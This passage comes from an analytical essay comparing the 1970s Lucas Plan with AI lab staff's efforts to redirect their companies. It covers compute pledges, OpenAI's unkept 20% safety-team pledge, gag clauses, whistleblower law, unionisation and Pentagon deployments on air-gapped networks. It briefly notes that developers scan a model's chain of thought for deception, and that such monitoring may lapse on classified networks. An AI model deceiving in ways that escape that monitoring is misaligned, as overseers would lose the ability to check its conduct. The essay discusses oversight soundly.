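The head of research could agree to a small trial. A permanent 5% allocation would need approval from the chief executive and probably the board, since it would leave less for training new models and serving customers. At Anthropic, the trustees could not order it, and staff could not decide it through their Class E shares. Suppliers have no vote, but management would still have to meet the financing and rent conditions in their contracts.

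Zinner reports that about $70.7 billion of Anthropic's contractual commitments, nearly all for computing and infrastructure, falls due in the twelve months after September 2026. Five per cent of that is about $3.5 billion. The lab would owe most of this money however it used the machines, so the true cost would be the revenue and research it gave up. That could be more or less than $3.5 billion, but the figure is a reasonable starting point.

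A health service would be the obvious buyer. Britain's National Health Service pays up to £20 million a year for access to a new antibiotic, regardless of how much of it doctors use. One year of the computing would take about 130 such payments to cover. The lab would also receive only part of each payment, because a drug company would have to run years of clinical trials and manufacture the medicine. The Lucas stewards had the same trouble with their medical products.

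Anthropic's staff may have a source of money that the Lucas workers lacked. The company has put 846.8 million of its own shares, worth about $70 billion at the offer price, into a Public Benefit Fund. If those who control the fund agreed, it could sell shares to pay for the antibiotic search for many years. Staff might also start with 0.1% of the computing, which would cost about $70 million a year. Management could approve that without changing the company's direction, but for the same reason it would be a far smaller achievement than the stewards had in mind.

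### OpenAI's 20% pledge

OpenAI made a much larger promise of this kind in July 2023, when it created a team to work out how people could control AI systems more intelligent than themselves. It said it would devote 20% of the computing power it had secured so far to this work over four years. Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder, and Jan Leike, a senior researcher, led the team. Management had publicly agreed to the team's purpose and one of its leaders sat on the board, which would not normally be true of a staff plan.

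The promise covered 20% of the computing power OpenAI had in mid-2023, not 20% of whatever it had later. If OpenAI's computing power tripled, the promised amount would be less than 7% of the new total. OpenAI also published no yearly schedule and no way for outsiders to check how much the team received.

Sutskever and Leike both left in May 2024, and OpenAI disbanded the team less than a year after forming it. Leike wrote that his colleagues had been "sailing against the wind" and had sometimes struggled to get computing power. That month *Fortune*, citing about half a dozen people familiar with the team, reported that OpenAI had never provided the promised 20% and had repeatedly turned down the team's requests for computing power. OpenAI continued safety research in other teams, but this did not fulfil the pledge.

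The team competed for computers with people building products. Management could postpone the team's requests each time a product needed more capacity, without announcing that it had dropped the promise. Lucas had similar freedom under the agreement of February 1979, which required it only to use its "best endeavours" on new products. A firmer agreement about computing would set the amount for each quarter, let someone outside management check the records, and specify what happens if the company falls short.

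### Leaving to found a new lab

Staff who cannot redirect their employer's work can leave and start another company, as the Florence workers did after losing their jobs. Dario Amodei and several colleagues left OpenAI at the end of 2020, largely because they disagreed with its approach to safety, and founded Anthropic the next year. There they could decide what to build without asking OpenAI's managers. Their special voting share has preserved that power. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic is preparing supervoting shares for its founders before the IPO*, their combined stake would otherwise have given them only limited say once the company went public.

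Defenders of this route argue that powerful AI is coming anyway, so it is better to have cautious people help build it. Anthropic's record offers some evidence for this. In September 2023 it published the first Responsible Scaling Policy, a set of safety conditions for training more powerful models, and other labs adopted their own versions. In 2026 it also refused the Pentagon's terms, something no staff campaign got Google to do.

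Critics reply that a new lab adds another competitor to the race it was meant to make safer. *The Trillion-Dollar Pause* quotes Anthropic's 2023 policy, which "implicitly requires us to temporarily pause training" if safety measures fall behind. Employees reportedly told one critic more than a dozen times that the policy bound them like Ulysses tied to the mast. In February 2026, Anthropic dropped its commitment to pause unilaterally. Mowshowitz interprets its share filing to mean that any slowdown must apply to the whole industry. By his account, Anthropic's central business plan is to have AI improve AI, and the company expects to lose to its rivals if that plan fails.

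The critics are right that independence from OpenAI did not free Anthropic from competition. But its refusal in February shows that the founders gained some freedom, and used it when doing so was expensive. Their employees lack that freedom, and a researcher who wants Anthropic to build something else has to persuade its managers, much as Amodei once had to persuade OpenAI's.

Starting a lab has also become far more expensive. Anthropic raised $124 million in its first funding round in 2021, and had raised $141 billion by October 2026, before its shares went on sale to the public. Famous researchers can still find backers. Sutskever started Safe Superintelligence a month after leaving OpenAI, and it soon raised $1 billion with about ten employees. Most lab staff could not do that, and even $1 billion would pay for only about five days of Anthropic's current commitments.

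## What AI lab staff can know and say

Anyone who might pay for a staff plan will want to know its cost and what other work it would displace. The Lucas stewards could answer part of this themselves, because each site could list its machines and skills, and they could launch the result at a press conference. The company's own plans were harder to get, because management gave each site only fragments. But an engineer could say, without revealing anything about the Tornado, that his factory could build a heat pump.

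An AI lab's most important machines are computers in distant data centres, so a researcher can learn little about their use in the office. To write a plan like the Lucas Plan, staff would need to know how much computing each project uses, what it costs and which customers pay for it. Anthropic's share filing gave outsiders some of the totals. Alphabet's published accounts do not show how DeepMind divides its computers among projects, and employees who know part of this have usually promised to keep it secret.

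### Liguori's resignation and the lifetime clause

Employment contracts can restrict what staff disclose, through confidentiality terms that cover information such as the design of an unreleased model, and what they criticise, through non-disparagement terms that apply even when the criticism is based on public facts. Sofia Liguori, the engineer who resigned from DeepMind in October 2026, made her employment agreement public. Steinhorn writes that it barred employees for life from sharing negative opinions about DeepMind.

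Liguori had worked on the kind of project that a staff plan might propose. Breese (2026) reports in *The Google Whistleblower Taking on Big Tech Over Its Role in Gaza* that her team, the Impact Accelerator, looked for beneficial uses of AI such as detecting pathogens and making crops more resilient. She joined in May 2023 knowing nothing about Project Nimbus, Google's contract with Israel. She became increasingly aware of it during maternity leave, and when she returned in August 2025 she wrote to urge her immediate colleagues to act.

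She then asked to discuss Nimbus at a team meeting, but a senior manager refused, so she posted links to news articles on internal channels instead. According to Liguori, the company deleted those containing the word "genocide" under a policy against "aggressive language". She stopped working in April, the day after news of the Pentagon deal broke, by taking sick leave and holiday. She formally resigned on 20 October. She told Breese that she had always been prepared for Google to dismiss her, but that "being sued by Google is different".

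Her departure and another researcher's led British colleagues to check their own contracts, according to IBTimes UK's *Google Researchers Protest Lifetime Gag They Say Could Silence Criticism* (2026). Several found the same clause. On 3 November the *Washington Post* reported that staff wanted Google to remove it so they could warn the public about the risks of AI. Radar Digital's *Google DeepMind* (2026) summarises the report, which drew on a contract and interviews with two employees. Dozens of people had joined an internal discussion, and some alluded to George Orwell's *1984*. *Google Staffers Say They're Being Silenced From Telling the Public the Truth* (Wilkins, 2026) quotes one employee as saying that the public "deserves to know" about possible harms and often had no other way to find out.

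Google replied that it did not enforce the restriction against former employees, and an executive told UK staff the same. According to Radar Digital, the company had also changed its contracts for new employees, removing the part that extended the ban beyond the end of employment. The A.V. Club's *NDA-bound Google researchers want freedom to publicly discuss AI risks* describes this less precisely, as removing the agreement altogether. Existing contracts stayed the same, but Steinhorn writes that by 1 December Google was considering amending those too.

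The staff had good reason to want the change in writing, since a manager's assurance is easier to withdraw than a contract term. "The reason is to basically intimidate people," one of them told the *Post*, even if no court would enforce the clause. But the concession, as reported, mostly helps people who have resigned. A staff plan needs authors who still work at the lab, and Google's reply did not promise that current staff could criticise the company in public.

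Even so, Fortune reported that several serving Google employees publicly criticised the Pentagon deal in the days after the company signed it. Turner was one of them, but he was based in California, and the reports about the lifetime clause concern British contracts.

Liguori told Steinhorn that no other frontier lab had such a restrictive clause. OpenAI had similar terms until May 2024, when reporters revealed that it asked departing staff to promise never to criticise the company, or risk losing shares they had already earned. OpenAI dropped the demand within days and released former employees from it. Both companies backed down quickly once the terms became public, which suggests that such clauses are hard to defend openly.

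### What management tells its own staff

Staff can make little use of freedom to speak if they don't know what their company is doing. Google's staff have learned much of what they know about its military work from outside the company. In October 2025, *+972* and Local Call published leaked documents showing that Google and Amazon had agreed to warn Israel, by a secret code, if a foreign court ordered them to hand over Israeli data. Turner writes in *Why I left Google DeepMind* that Google never announced the Pentagon deal internally.

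Staff may not learn the reasons even for a decision they would welcome. When Google stopped bidding for the drone contract after its ethics review, it officially cited a lack of "resourcing". If management had explained the decision, employees could have learned something about which military work their managers considered unacceptable.

Assessments of existing contracts may be equally hard to see. Liguori says in Ette Media's *Public still unaware of Google's complicity* (2026) that an outside consultancy and people inside Google warned the company about Nimbus in advance. She says the recommendation was to withhold AI tools and write the company's AI principles into the contract. If she is right, somebody had already done part of the analysis a staff plan would need, but the engineers building the tools had no say in how Google used it.

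While she still worked at Google, Liguori told Bloomberg that the company had responded to workers' concerns by encouraging them to trust the leadership. "But it's all left very broad," she added, in a remark reprinted by IBTimes UK.

Gathering information from colleagues is difficult too. The Lucas combine had its own network of elected stewards and could send a questionnaire to every site. Turner understood that Google disapproved of organising through its large internal channels, so he approached people privately about his petition. That worked for collecting signatures, but a skills audit would need detailed answers from people in many teams, including those who disagreed with him. Staff could use a union's systems or private accounts, but they would have to avoid collecting confidential material, which could put both organisers and respondents at risk.

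### Models on classified networks

An ordinary customer's request to a model normally goes to computers that the developer or its cloud partner controls. The developer can scan requests for signs of misuse and close the accounts of customers who break its rules. A classified military network works differently because it is "air-gapped", or physically separated from the public internet.

Google already sells a version of its cloud that customers can run on their own premises without an internet connection. Turner did not know the technical details of the Pentagon deal, but guesses that it works in roughly the same way. Google would deliver servers containing Gemini, and soldiers and analysts would send their requests to those servers. The military would have "API access", meaning that its software could send requests to the model and receive answers, but the requests would never reach Google.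 Managers had offered API access as a reassurance. Turner considers this misleading because people usually associate the term with a service that the developer can supervise.

Staff had made the same objection in a letter to Pichai before Google signed. About two-fifths of the signatories worked in the AI division and another two-fifths in the cloud business, according to ICTbusiness' *Google Employees Sign Letter Against Military AI Use*. They argued that harmful uses could occur "without our knowledge or the power to stop them", and that Google could rule this out only by refusing all classified work. Semafor's *Google staff protest AI-Pentagon deal* (2026) notes that Google had reportedly proposed limits on surveillance and autonomous weapons similar to Anthropic's. By the staff's reasoning, such limits would mean little if nobody at the company could check them.

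As a safety check, developers look for signs of deception in a model's chain of thought, the text it writes while working through a task. Turner also fears that by default nobody with the right training would do this inside the classified network, though he does not want Google's engineers reading military secrets. Some engineers may hold security clearances and support the system on site, but even they could not lawfully tell their colleagues what they had seen.

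A DeepMind researcher may not know whether the Pentagon uses Gemini to draft supply forms or to choose targets. Lucas workers also did not know how a Tornado was used after it left the factory, but they knew they were making parts for a strike aircraft, and they could read the order.

Google's lack of a veto over lawful uses is another obstacle. According to Breese, the Nimbus contract likewise prevents Google and Amazon from denying service to particular parts of the Israeli state. So even if staff discovered a use they found intolerable and persuaded management to oppose it, the company might have to choose between accepting it and trying to leave the whole contract. Moving to a competitor would not solve the problem for most staff. EconoTimes' *Google DeepMind Resignations Put Pentagon AI Oversight Under Scrutiny* (2026) reports that the defence department named eight companies in its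 1 May agreements for AI on classified networks.

Outside inspection could solve part of this problem. Turner's framework would have let a neutral auditor, chosen jointly by the company and the government, check compliance without revealing operational details to ordinary staff. Employees would at least have the auditor's conclusion, though they would still have to trust it.

### One model for a hospital and an army

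Arms conversion usually starts from a product that workers can identify. The Vickers stewards, for example, could propose that the Elswick works stop making tanks. Lucas was a harder case because it made similar equipment for civil and military aircraft. But it had separate orders for each, so historians can estimate the military share of its output.

A general-purpose model has no such product line. Suppose a team improves Gemini's ability to find a few important facts in thousands of pages. A hospital could use the improvement to check a patient's records before an operation, and an intelligence agency could use it to search intercepted messages. Because the same work serves both, nobody could calculate what share of a researcher's week was military, and the researcher could not convert that share to civilian use.

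A lab could therefore give staff every civil project they asked for and supply the army with a better model as a result. Liguori came to this conclusion about her own work, which she called "the nice face of the devil". She also said that no good technology could come from inside such companies. The last claim goes too far, because a grid operator that wastes less electricity emits less carbon whatever else Google sells. But she was right that her project did nothing to reduce the military work.

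Staff could still try to redirect a lab's work in three ways. They could ask for more specialised systems, such as AlphaFold, DeepMind's model for predicting the shapes of proteins, which is no use for choosing bombing targets. They could ask for money and people to adapt general models to civil needs, since a hospital needs testing, training and links to its records as well as a model. And they could look for the parts of supplying the military that require separate work. The Pentagon contract, for example, requires Google to help adjust the model's safety settings and filters when the government asks. Staff could identify and refuse that job, even though they could not identify a military share of the underlying research.

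### Who has the practical knowledge

The division between planners and makers that Cooley criticised is weaker among AI researchers, who often design an experiment, write the code and run it themselves. They have plenty of tacit knowledge, such as a sense of which training run is about to fail or which promising result will not hold at a larger scale. The wider gap in an AI lab is between the people who build a model and those who check its answers or watch customers use it.

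| Group | What they can usually see | What they usually cannot see |
|---|---|---|
| Researchers | Their own experiments, methods and computing allowance | Other teams' budgets, contract terms and most customers' use |
| Safety testers | Dangerous abilities and failures of safeguards, often before release | The full commercial case for a release, and use on classified networks |
| Deployment engineers | What a customer wants, where the model fails in daily work and what the service costs to run | Unreleased research and other customers' contracts |
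| Outsourced data workers | Large numbers of individual questions, answers and mistakes | Often the purpose of the task, and sometimes the client's name |

Staff access varies by company and by job, and it can change when management reorganises. Blueprint for Free Speech's *Google shakeup sparks fears over AI safety* reports that Google was moving its 90-person AI responsibility team out of DeepMind and into its global affairs department. Critics feared that the team would lose access, independence and some of its ability to detect threats. Safety testers need to see a model while engineers are still developing it, so a team that arrives late may be able to describe a danger but not to suggest a cheaper design that avoids it.

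Deployment engineers probably have the knowledge most like what the Lucas workers gained from the hobcart, because they meet the people who use the product. An engineer who has spent months in a hospital may know that doctors ignore a diagnostic tool because it takes four minutes to open, which no laboratory test would reveal. She is also the most likely to have signed the hospital's own confidentiality terms, which may limit what she can say.

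Data workers write sample answers, rank a model's replies and label text or images. Some are nurses, lawyers or programmers whom contractors hire for their expertise, and these experts could tell researchers a lot about where a model is wrong in their field. But data workers usually work for another company, often in another country, and may know less than anyone about what their work is used for. The Intercept reported in 2019 that Google had used gig workers to label images for Project Maven, apparently without telling them about the drone programme. Any plan that relied only on research staff would leave data workers out, much as Holtwell feared.

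No group in the table knows enough to write a credible plan alone. A proposal for a hospital system, for instance, would need a researcher to estimate the computing power required, a tester to judge the dangers, a deployment engineer to describe conditions on the ward, and data workers with medical training to check the system's answers. Contracts that stop these people from sharing what they know would hinder such a plan more than the ban on public criticism would.

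### The case for secrecy

Labs have legitimate reasons to keep some information confidential. A thief who copied a model's weights, the numbers that determine its behaviour, could run it without the developer's safeguards. A detailed report on how testers got dangerous biological advice from a model could help others do the same. Hospitals expect their patients' data to stay private, and a leaked military plan could get people killed.

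Commercial secrecy also limits what staff can say. If they published how many computers a lab was devoting to its next model, competitors could estimate when the model would be released. Google's noncompete terms stop some staff from joining a rival for a time. TechRepublic's *Some AI Talent 'In Despair' Reportedly About Google DeepMind's Noncompete Rules* quotes Google defending them by citing "the sensitive nature of our work". The Lucas stewards used secrecy too, keeping most of their own plan from management.

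Staff may also be wrong. Spider's Web's *Google rozwija potężną AI. Pracownicy żądają prawa do ostrzegania* (2026) points out that an employee does not become an impartial judge by criticising her employer. She may misjudge a risk or know only some of the facts. Secrecy makes this problem worse, because nobody outside can correct her and colleagues who know the missing facts cannot answer.

These arguments justify confidentiality terms much better than a lifetime ban on criticism. A former employee who says that Google should not sell AI to armies reveals no weights, test results or patient records. If she did reveal them, the confidentiality term would already cover it. Staff can also write a plan without detailed secrets. If they want 5% of a lab's computing to go to medicine, they need to know roughly what that computing costs, but they do not have to publish the design of the next model.

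### What whistleblower law protects

Whistleblower laws limit what employers can enforce, but legislators wrote them for people who report wrongdoing or danger.

| Place | Reports with protection | Protection for going to the press |
|---|---|---|
| Britain | Crimes, breaches of legal duty, dangers to health and safety, environmental damage and cover-ups | Yes, under strict conditions |
| California, frontier AI law | Catastrophic dangers and breaches of the law itself, if the employee works on managing the gravest safety risks | No |
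| European Union | Breaches of EU law in listed fields, including the AI Act | Yes, usually after official channels have failed or in an emergency |

In Britain, a contract term is void if it would prevent a worker from making a protected report. To be protected, a worker who goes to a newspaper must reasonably believe that the information is substantially true, must not be acting for personal gain, and must normally have tried the employer or a regulator first or have good reason to fear doing so. The law does not protect a disclosure that is itself a crime, and this excludes most leaks of classified information.

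California's frontier AI law, in force since January 2026, lets certain staff report catastrophic dangers to the state's attorney general, federal authorities or responsible people within the company. A danger counts as catastrophic if a single incident could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause over $1 billion in damage, and if it involves certain kinds of AI misuse or loss of control. The definition excludes lawful activity by the federal government, so it would not cover a researcher's concerns about the Pentagon's lawful use of Gemini. Another state law protects any employee who reports a suspected legal violation to the authorities, but it is of little help when the use is legal.

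EU whistleblower rules protect a wider range of people, including subcontractors' staff, and have covered breaches of the AI Act since August 2026. The act does not apply to systems used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes.

None of these laws gives staff a general right to publish an alternative plan. Suppose DeepMind employees published a document with three chapters: one describing a dangerous fault that managers had concealed, one revealing how much computing DeepMind uses for each project, and one proposing ways to use AI to help hospitals. A British court might protect the chapter about the fault. It would probably treat publishing the computing figures as a breach of confidence, because spending money on the wrong project is not a legal offence. The hospital proposal would need no whistleblower protection if the employees used only public information and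 their general skills, but the company could still object to any criticism of its existing work.

American labour law protects staff who speak publicly about their pay and conditions, but it might not protect lab staff who criticise only their employer's products. In 1953 the Supreme Court upheld the dismissal of television technicians who had handed out leaflets attacking the quality of their station's programmes. The technicians were in a contract dispute at the time, but the leaflets did not mention it.

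Britain may soon restrict non-disclosure agreements further. In November 2026 the prime minister, Andy Burnham, promised that victims of crime or workplace harassment would be free to speak even if they had signed one. Bot Mutiny's *Meta Whistleblower Sarah Wynn-Williams Urges Burnham to Make UK NDA Ban Retrospective* (2026) reports that Wynn-Williams, a former Facebook executive, welcomed this but wanted it to apply to AI insiders too, because "the people who know are on the inside". As reported, Burnham's promise would not help someone who wanted to publish a plan for a lab's computers.

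### Asking the company for information

British staff have other legal ways to obtain facts, which may suit a plan better. A recognised union can require an employer to disclose information it needs for bargaining. The right covers only subjects on which the employer recognises the union, so a union recognised only for pay, hours and holidays could not use it to obtain details of Google's military contracts. An employer can also refuse on grounds of national security or serious harm to its business.

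Under separate regulations, 2% of a company's employees, with a minimum of 15 people, can ask for a formal system of information and consultation. In a workforce of 1,200, that would be 24 people. If the two sides cannot agree on a system, default rules require the company to inform elected representatives about how its activities and finances are likely to develop. The Lucas stewards had to piece together similar information for themselves. The right to request a system does not depend on union recognition. But the company can withhold information that would seriously harm it if disclosed, and can require the representatives to keep the rest confidential. The representatives could use confidential information to write a better proposal for management, though perhaps not to show the public how they had worked out the cost.

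## The pace of AI research and the bargaining power of staff

Even if staff obtain the figures they need, those figures will soon be out of date. The Lucas stewards had less trouble with this, because a plan based on what Lucas could make in 1975 still described the company fairly well four years later. The Tornado, for example, first flew in August 1974, three months before the stewards met Benn, and no squadron had received it when they reached their agreement with the company in February 1979.

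### The two timelines

| Stage | Dates | Months |
|---|---|---|
| Lucas: meeting with Benn to publication of the plan | November 1974 to January 1976 | 14 |
| Lucas: publication to the three-way meeting | January 1976 to February 1979 | 37 |
| DeepMind: dropped weapons pledge to request for recognition | February 2025 to May 2026 | 15 |
| DeepMind: request to application for recognition | May to November 2026 | 6 |

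The DeepMind staff are not really ahead of the Lucas stewards, although their campaign has taken 21 months so far and the Lucas campaign took 51 in all. The Lucas stewards wrote a plan of 1,000 pages or more in their first 14 months. The DeepMind staff needed 15 months to get as far as a letter, partly because they began without a network of elected representatives. They still have no plan, agreement or ballot result.

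Google released three generations of Gemini in those 21 months (2.5, 3 and 4), with about 18 models in all, excluding image generators. One of them, Gemini 4 Hydrogen, came out on 12 November 2026, the day the unions applied to the arbitration committee.

A campaign as long as the Lucas campaign would have fared worse. If it had ended in December 2026, it would have begun in September 2022, two months before OpenAI released ChatGPT. Staff would have published their plan in November 2023, a few weeks before the first Gemini model came out, and would have spent the next three years trying to get a meeting about it.

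The pace has been uneven, though. Google released only smaller models between February and the end of September 2026, when it showed a new top model, Gemini 4 Argon, to a small group of cybersecurity partners. *Google unveils long-awaited Gemini 4* (Mills, 2026) described this as a long gap. Releases then came quickly. The lab's new chief announced general access on 13 October in *Gemini 4 Argon* (Kavukcuoglu, 2026) and a successor four weeks later in *Gemini 4 Carbon is now available* (Kavukcuoglu, 2026). Google had withdrawn Argon by early December.

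Management can also make decisions much faster than staff can organise. Google accepted terms similar to "any lawful use" less than four months after the Pentagon demanded them in a memo. At Lucas, too, politics overtook the stewards more than technology did. They got their study group in February 1979, and the government that had brokered it lost office in May.

### Which parts of a plan last

Proposals that depend on what a particular model can do will age fastest. Suppose DeepMind staff had proposed early in 2026 that Google translate medical textbooks for countries that have few of them. Gemini 3 Pro could write at most 64,000 tokens at a time, very roughly 48,000 words, so the engineers would have needed software to split each book, translate the pieces separately and keep the medical terms consistent. Gemini 4 Argon raised the limit to a million tokens, enough to translate most textbooks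 in a single pass. Much of the engineering would have become unnecessary and the cost estimate would have been wrong, but medical students in those countries would have needed the books as much as before.

The Lucas stewards' list shows the same thing. Their heat pump ran on gas, and nearly all the heat pumps that households later bought were electric, but the need to heat homes with less fuel lasted. Staff planning new work for an AI lab would therefore do better to describe the need and the users in detail and choose the model only when work begins.

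Criteria for accepting or refusing customers last longer. Turner's standard that a person must form an independent judgement about each attack concerns what the person does, so it would apply to Gemini 4 as well as to Gemini 3. Google's 2018 list of forbidden applications did not become technically obsolete either. The company dropped it because management changed its mind, which can happen whether research moves quickly or slowly.

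For a share of computing to keep its value, staff would need to define it as a percentage of what the lab has each quarter. OpenAI's 20% pledge to its safety team became a smaller share of total computing as the company bought more computers.

The right to refuse work gives individual researchers leverage only while the company needs them. If a manager can give the same task to an AI system, a researcher who refuses it keeps her conscience clear but doesn't stop the work.

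### How scarce the researchers are

DeepMind's organisers believe the company does need them. Everyone Steinhorn interviewed said the London office had unusual leverage because its researchers are hard to replace. They also said the human resources team worried so much about departures that the lab had made no layoffs in years. But she interviewed union supporters, and her newsletter, Hard Reset, belongs to The Worker Agency, a communications firm that works for labour campaigns. The organisers are also about to hold a ballot, which gives them good reason to sound confident.

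Their view has some academic support, but less than it first appears. *AI Workers, Geopolitics, and Algorithmic Collective Action* (Reis, 2025) attributes AI workers' bargaining power to high demand and limited supply. However, it is a position paper by an Oxford researcher that takes this point from earlier work by Haydn Belfield and adds no new data on pay or hiring.

The sums employers have paid or offered are better evidence. In 2024 Google made a deal with the start-up Character.AI that brought back Noam Shazeer, one of the inventors of the design behind today's language models. The *Wall Street Journal* reported that Google paid $2.7 billion, which also covered a licence to the start-up's technology. In June 2025 Sam Altman said that Meta had offered some of OpenAI's staff signing bonuses of $100 million. Altman was complaining about a competitor, and a Meta executive replied that only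 a few senior recruits could expect anything like that much. Google's use of noncompete terms is further evidence, since a company has little reason to keep people from joining its rivals if it can easily replace them.

Turnover figures are more ambiguous. The venture capital firm SignalFire estimated in 2025 that DeepMind kept 78% of its staff for at least two years, compared with 67% at OpenAI and 64% at Meta. Even with the highest retention of the three, DeepMind copes with losing about one in five people within two years. Resignations spread over many months give managers time to hire, but a strike or a mass departure like the one OpenAI's staff threatened in 2023 would not.

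All of this concerns a small group at the top of the profession, and most Google employees are in a weaker position. Stan reports that members of the Alphabet Workers Union in the United States rallied for job protections in July 2026, which suggests that they did not think themselves irreplaceable. The proposed bargaining unit at DeepMind includes staff in product roles as well as famous researchers. Shazeer's market value does little to help a colleague who tests the Gemini app unless the two act together.

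Steinhorn also suggests that AI changes too quickly for a lab to train replacements, since a new model may arrive before they have learned the old one. This is less convincing, because existing staff have to learn each new model too, and rapid change reduces the value of their experience. Researchers also move between labs and bring most of their skills with them.

### What a strike would stop

Sofia Liguori told Steinhorn that systems like Gemini, Claude and ChatGPT need continuous maintenance and that the companies "cannot afford strikes", though she added that she was not saying a strike was close. According to JBizNews' *Google DeepMind UK Staff Move to Unionize*, intense competition in AI could make the organisers' planned "research strikes" more disruptive.

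A strike in London would probably not shut Gemini down, because Google's released models run in its data centres and engineers elsewhere in the company could keep most of the service going. It would disrupt work on the next model more, because training a large model takes a series of experiments and decisions, and a few specialists may be the only people who know why the last attempt failed. The Lucas stewards exploited a similar weakness when they stopped selected parts from moving between factories.

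The cost of idle computers gives a rough idea of how much pressure a strike could apply. Anthropic's contracts commit it to spending about $70.7 billion in a year, or nearly $1.4 billion a week. If a strike at a lab of that size left a tenth of the computing idle, the lab would waste about $136 million a week. Twelve hundred strikers with average pay of $1 million a year, probably a generous assumption, would together lose about $23 million a week. But management could reduce its loss by renting out the machines or giving them to researchers still working, so $136 million is closer to a maximum.

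Google has also shown that it can survive a delay, since it remained one of the leading developers in 2026 despite going more than seven months without a new top model. The delay still hurt the company. Mills thought Argon could help it catch up a great deal, and Nolan linked missed deadlines to the change of leadership in August. Managers may therefore fear a strike even if the company could withstand one.

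A strike of this kind suits demands that management can meet by signing a document. Google could restore the weapons pledge or add a conscience clause to its contracts in a day. Developing an antibiotic or equipping a hospital would take much longer, and staff would have to keep checking for years that Google was doing it.

It is also uncertain how many staff would take part. Reis credits earlier activism partly to a shared culture among AI workers, but mentions signs that resistance to military work has weakened. One DeepMind employee told Steinhorn that Americans in the field worry more about AI's threat to human existence than about contracts with defence departments. The employee also called Anthropic's staff "Dario-pilled", meaning devoted to their chief executive, though some there were becoming interested in organising because they disliked how the company's governance concentrated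 power. This is a competitor's impression of Anthropic, but if it is even partly right, staff at different labs would not readily strike over the same demand.

### Automation of AI research

The organisers want a union soon because they expect companies to claim that AI can replace researchers too. How much time they have depends on how fast AI takes over the work of building AI.

In October 2026 Google DeepMind reported that AI was writing most of its production code but had not significantly sped up its overall progress. According to Decrypt's *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet* (2026), about 88% of code changes still needed a human to steer or contribute. This is good evidence that the lab still needed people, but it does not show how many.

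Suppose ten programmers used to make 100 changes a week. With AI the team makes 1,000, and people contribute to 880 of them. If each contribution takes a twentieth of the time a whole change used to take, the human work equals the work of 44 old changes, which fewer than five people could do. The company might keep all ten and aim for more changes, or it might decide it could cope with a strike by five of them.

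Six weeks later, the lab's chief, Kavukcuoglu, sounded more enthusiastic. In an interview summarised in The News International's *Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases* (2026), he called recursive self-improvement, or using AI to help design, train and debug its successors, a major factor in the lab's growing capabilities. His remark and the October report are compatible if AI helps with many steps while people still limit the speed of the slowest ones. He was also promoting a run of new models. Even if AI assists scientists, they still have work they can withhold.

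Forecasts differ by decades. *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (2026), from the AI Futures Project, predicts that AI able to replace the best human AI researchers will probably arrive in 2027, unless there is a substantial deliberate slowdown. The group had recently shortened its estimates sharply, so they could change again. In *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026), the Forecasting Research Institute asked when AI would outperform strong professionals in every mainly non-physical occupation. The median expert said 2050, assuming it happened this century, and the median for forecasters with the best records was 2047. This is a much harder test than replacing AI researchers alone, and the panel answered in April and May, before the rapid advances of the autumn.

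If the faster forecast is right, the DeepMind staff may lose most of their leverage within about a year of their application. Another 21 months at their present pace would take them to August 2028. If the slower forecast is right, they could spend ten years building a union and still have some leverage. Since nobody knows which forecast is closer, it makes sense to ask first for things management can grant quickly.

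An early agreement could outlast the staff shortage that produced it, but only if it binds the company. When the Central Arbitration Committee orders recognition, the employer normally has to wait three years before applying to end it. But British law presumes that a collective agreement is not an enforceable contract unless the two sides state in writing that it is. A right to refuse projects would be safer in each employee's contract, which a court can enforce. Even then, the company could make the employee redundant if it no longer needed her work.

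The Lucas combine tried to deal with automation by vetting new machines before members would use them. An equivalent at DeepMind would be an agreement on which research decisions a person must make. Another union, Prospect, already wants a say in how Google introduces AI at its British offices. That is easier to bring into bargaining than a military contract because it affects people's jobs. Unlike the Lucas designers, DeepMind's researchers are building the systems that may weaken their own bargaining power.

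### Whether a rival would take the work

Scarce staff have less power over a customer that can use other suppliers, as the Pentagon did in 2026. Nine weeks after the deadline it had given Anthropic, the Pentagon had agreements with eight companies for AI on classified networks.

Replacing Anthropic took effort. The Pentagon allowed six months to phase out its products, and officials probably would not have threatened the company with a wartime production law if an equally good supplier had been ready. A refusal can therefore delay military work and make it more expensive, particularly when one supplier is well ahead. It may also affect the terms other companies accept, since OpenAI said its deal protected Anthropic's two limits.

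By May the Pentagon had enough suppliers that a refusal by Google alone would probably have made little difference to what the armed forces could do. Staff who only want to avoid taking part can accept this, but those who want to reduce the military use of AI would need people at several labs to refuse together.

Lucas workers at Burnley won in 1972 because workers at the company's other sites supported them. DeepMind's staff would need support from staff at OpenAI, Anthropic and other companies, and British law does not protect a strike in support of workers at a different employer. They can still act together without striking, as researchers at Google and OpenAI did when they signed the court brief in Anthropic's defence. A common standard such as Turner's framework would also weaken management's argument that refusing a contract only hands it to a competitor.

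Competition affects redirection differently. No rival would take over a lab's antibiotic research in order to hurt it, but the lab would have less computing left for its main models. If its total computing doubles every *T* months and it gives up a share *s*, it falls behind by

*T* × log₂(1 / (1 − *s*)).

With a doubling time of 12 months, giving up 5% of its computing would delay the lab by about 27 days, and giving up 20% would delay it by nearly four months. The formula assumes that progress depends only on computing, so it leaves out the effect of moving researchers to the new project. Still, 27 days is about the time between Argon and Carbon, and much less than the gap Google faced earlier in 2026. Competition is therefore a weak reason for managers to refuse 5%, though they could reasonably worry about giving up 20%.

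### Drafting a plan with AI

AI tools could save staff much of the work that the stewards did by hand. A model can summarise hundreds of questionnaire replies, find existing products that resemble a proposal, and estimate costs from public prices. By Albury's count, the Lucas combine studied only twelve of its 150 products in any detail. A small group could now get a first assessment of all 150 in a few days and spend its own time on the most promising. The group would have to check the results, since an estimate based on the published price of a dialysis machine may differ from what hospitals pay.

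AI would have shortened the campaign only modestly, because most of the delay came from the company, the ministers and the Confederation. If it had cut the stewards' drafting from 14 months to two, and nothing else had changed, the campaign would have taken 39 months instead of 51. Turner had the same experience on a smaller scale. He wrote his framework within a month but never received an assessment.

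Some of the time spent drafting the plan was also useful in itself. An AI model could have produced the inventory of machines, but the stewards would not have learned to think like planners, and a model could not have replaced the votes that committed delegates to the plan. Reis makes a related argument for participatory design, a method that began as a way to help workers and unions deal with the arrival of computers. She proposes that AI workers develop tools for thinking about the political effects of their work, and that taking part should matter more than what they produce. She suggests they ask how design choices serve states and what resistance is possible from within, but not what they would rather make, as the Lucas questionnaire did.

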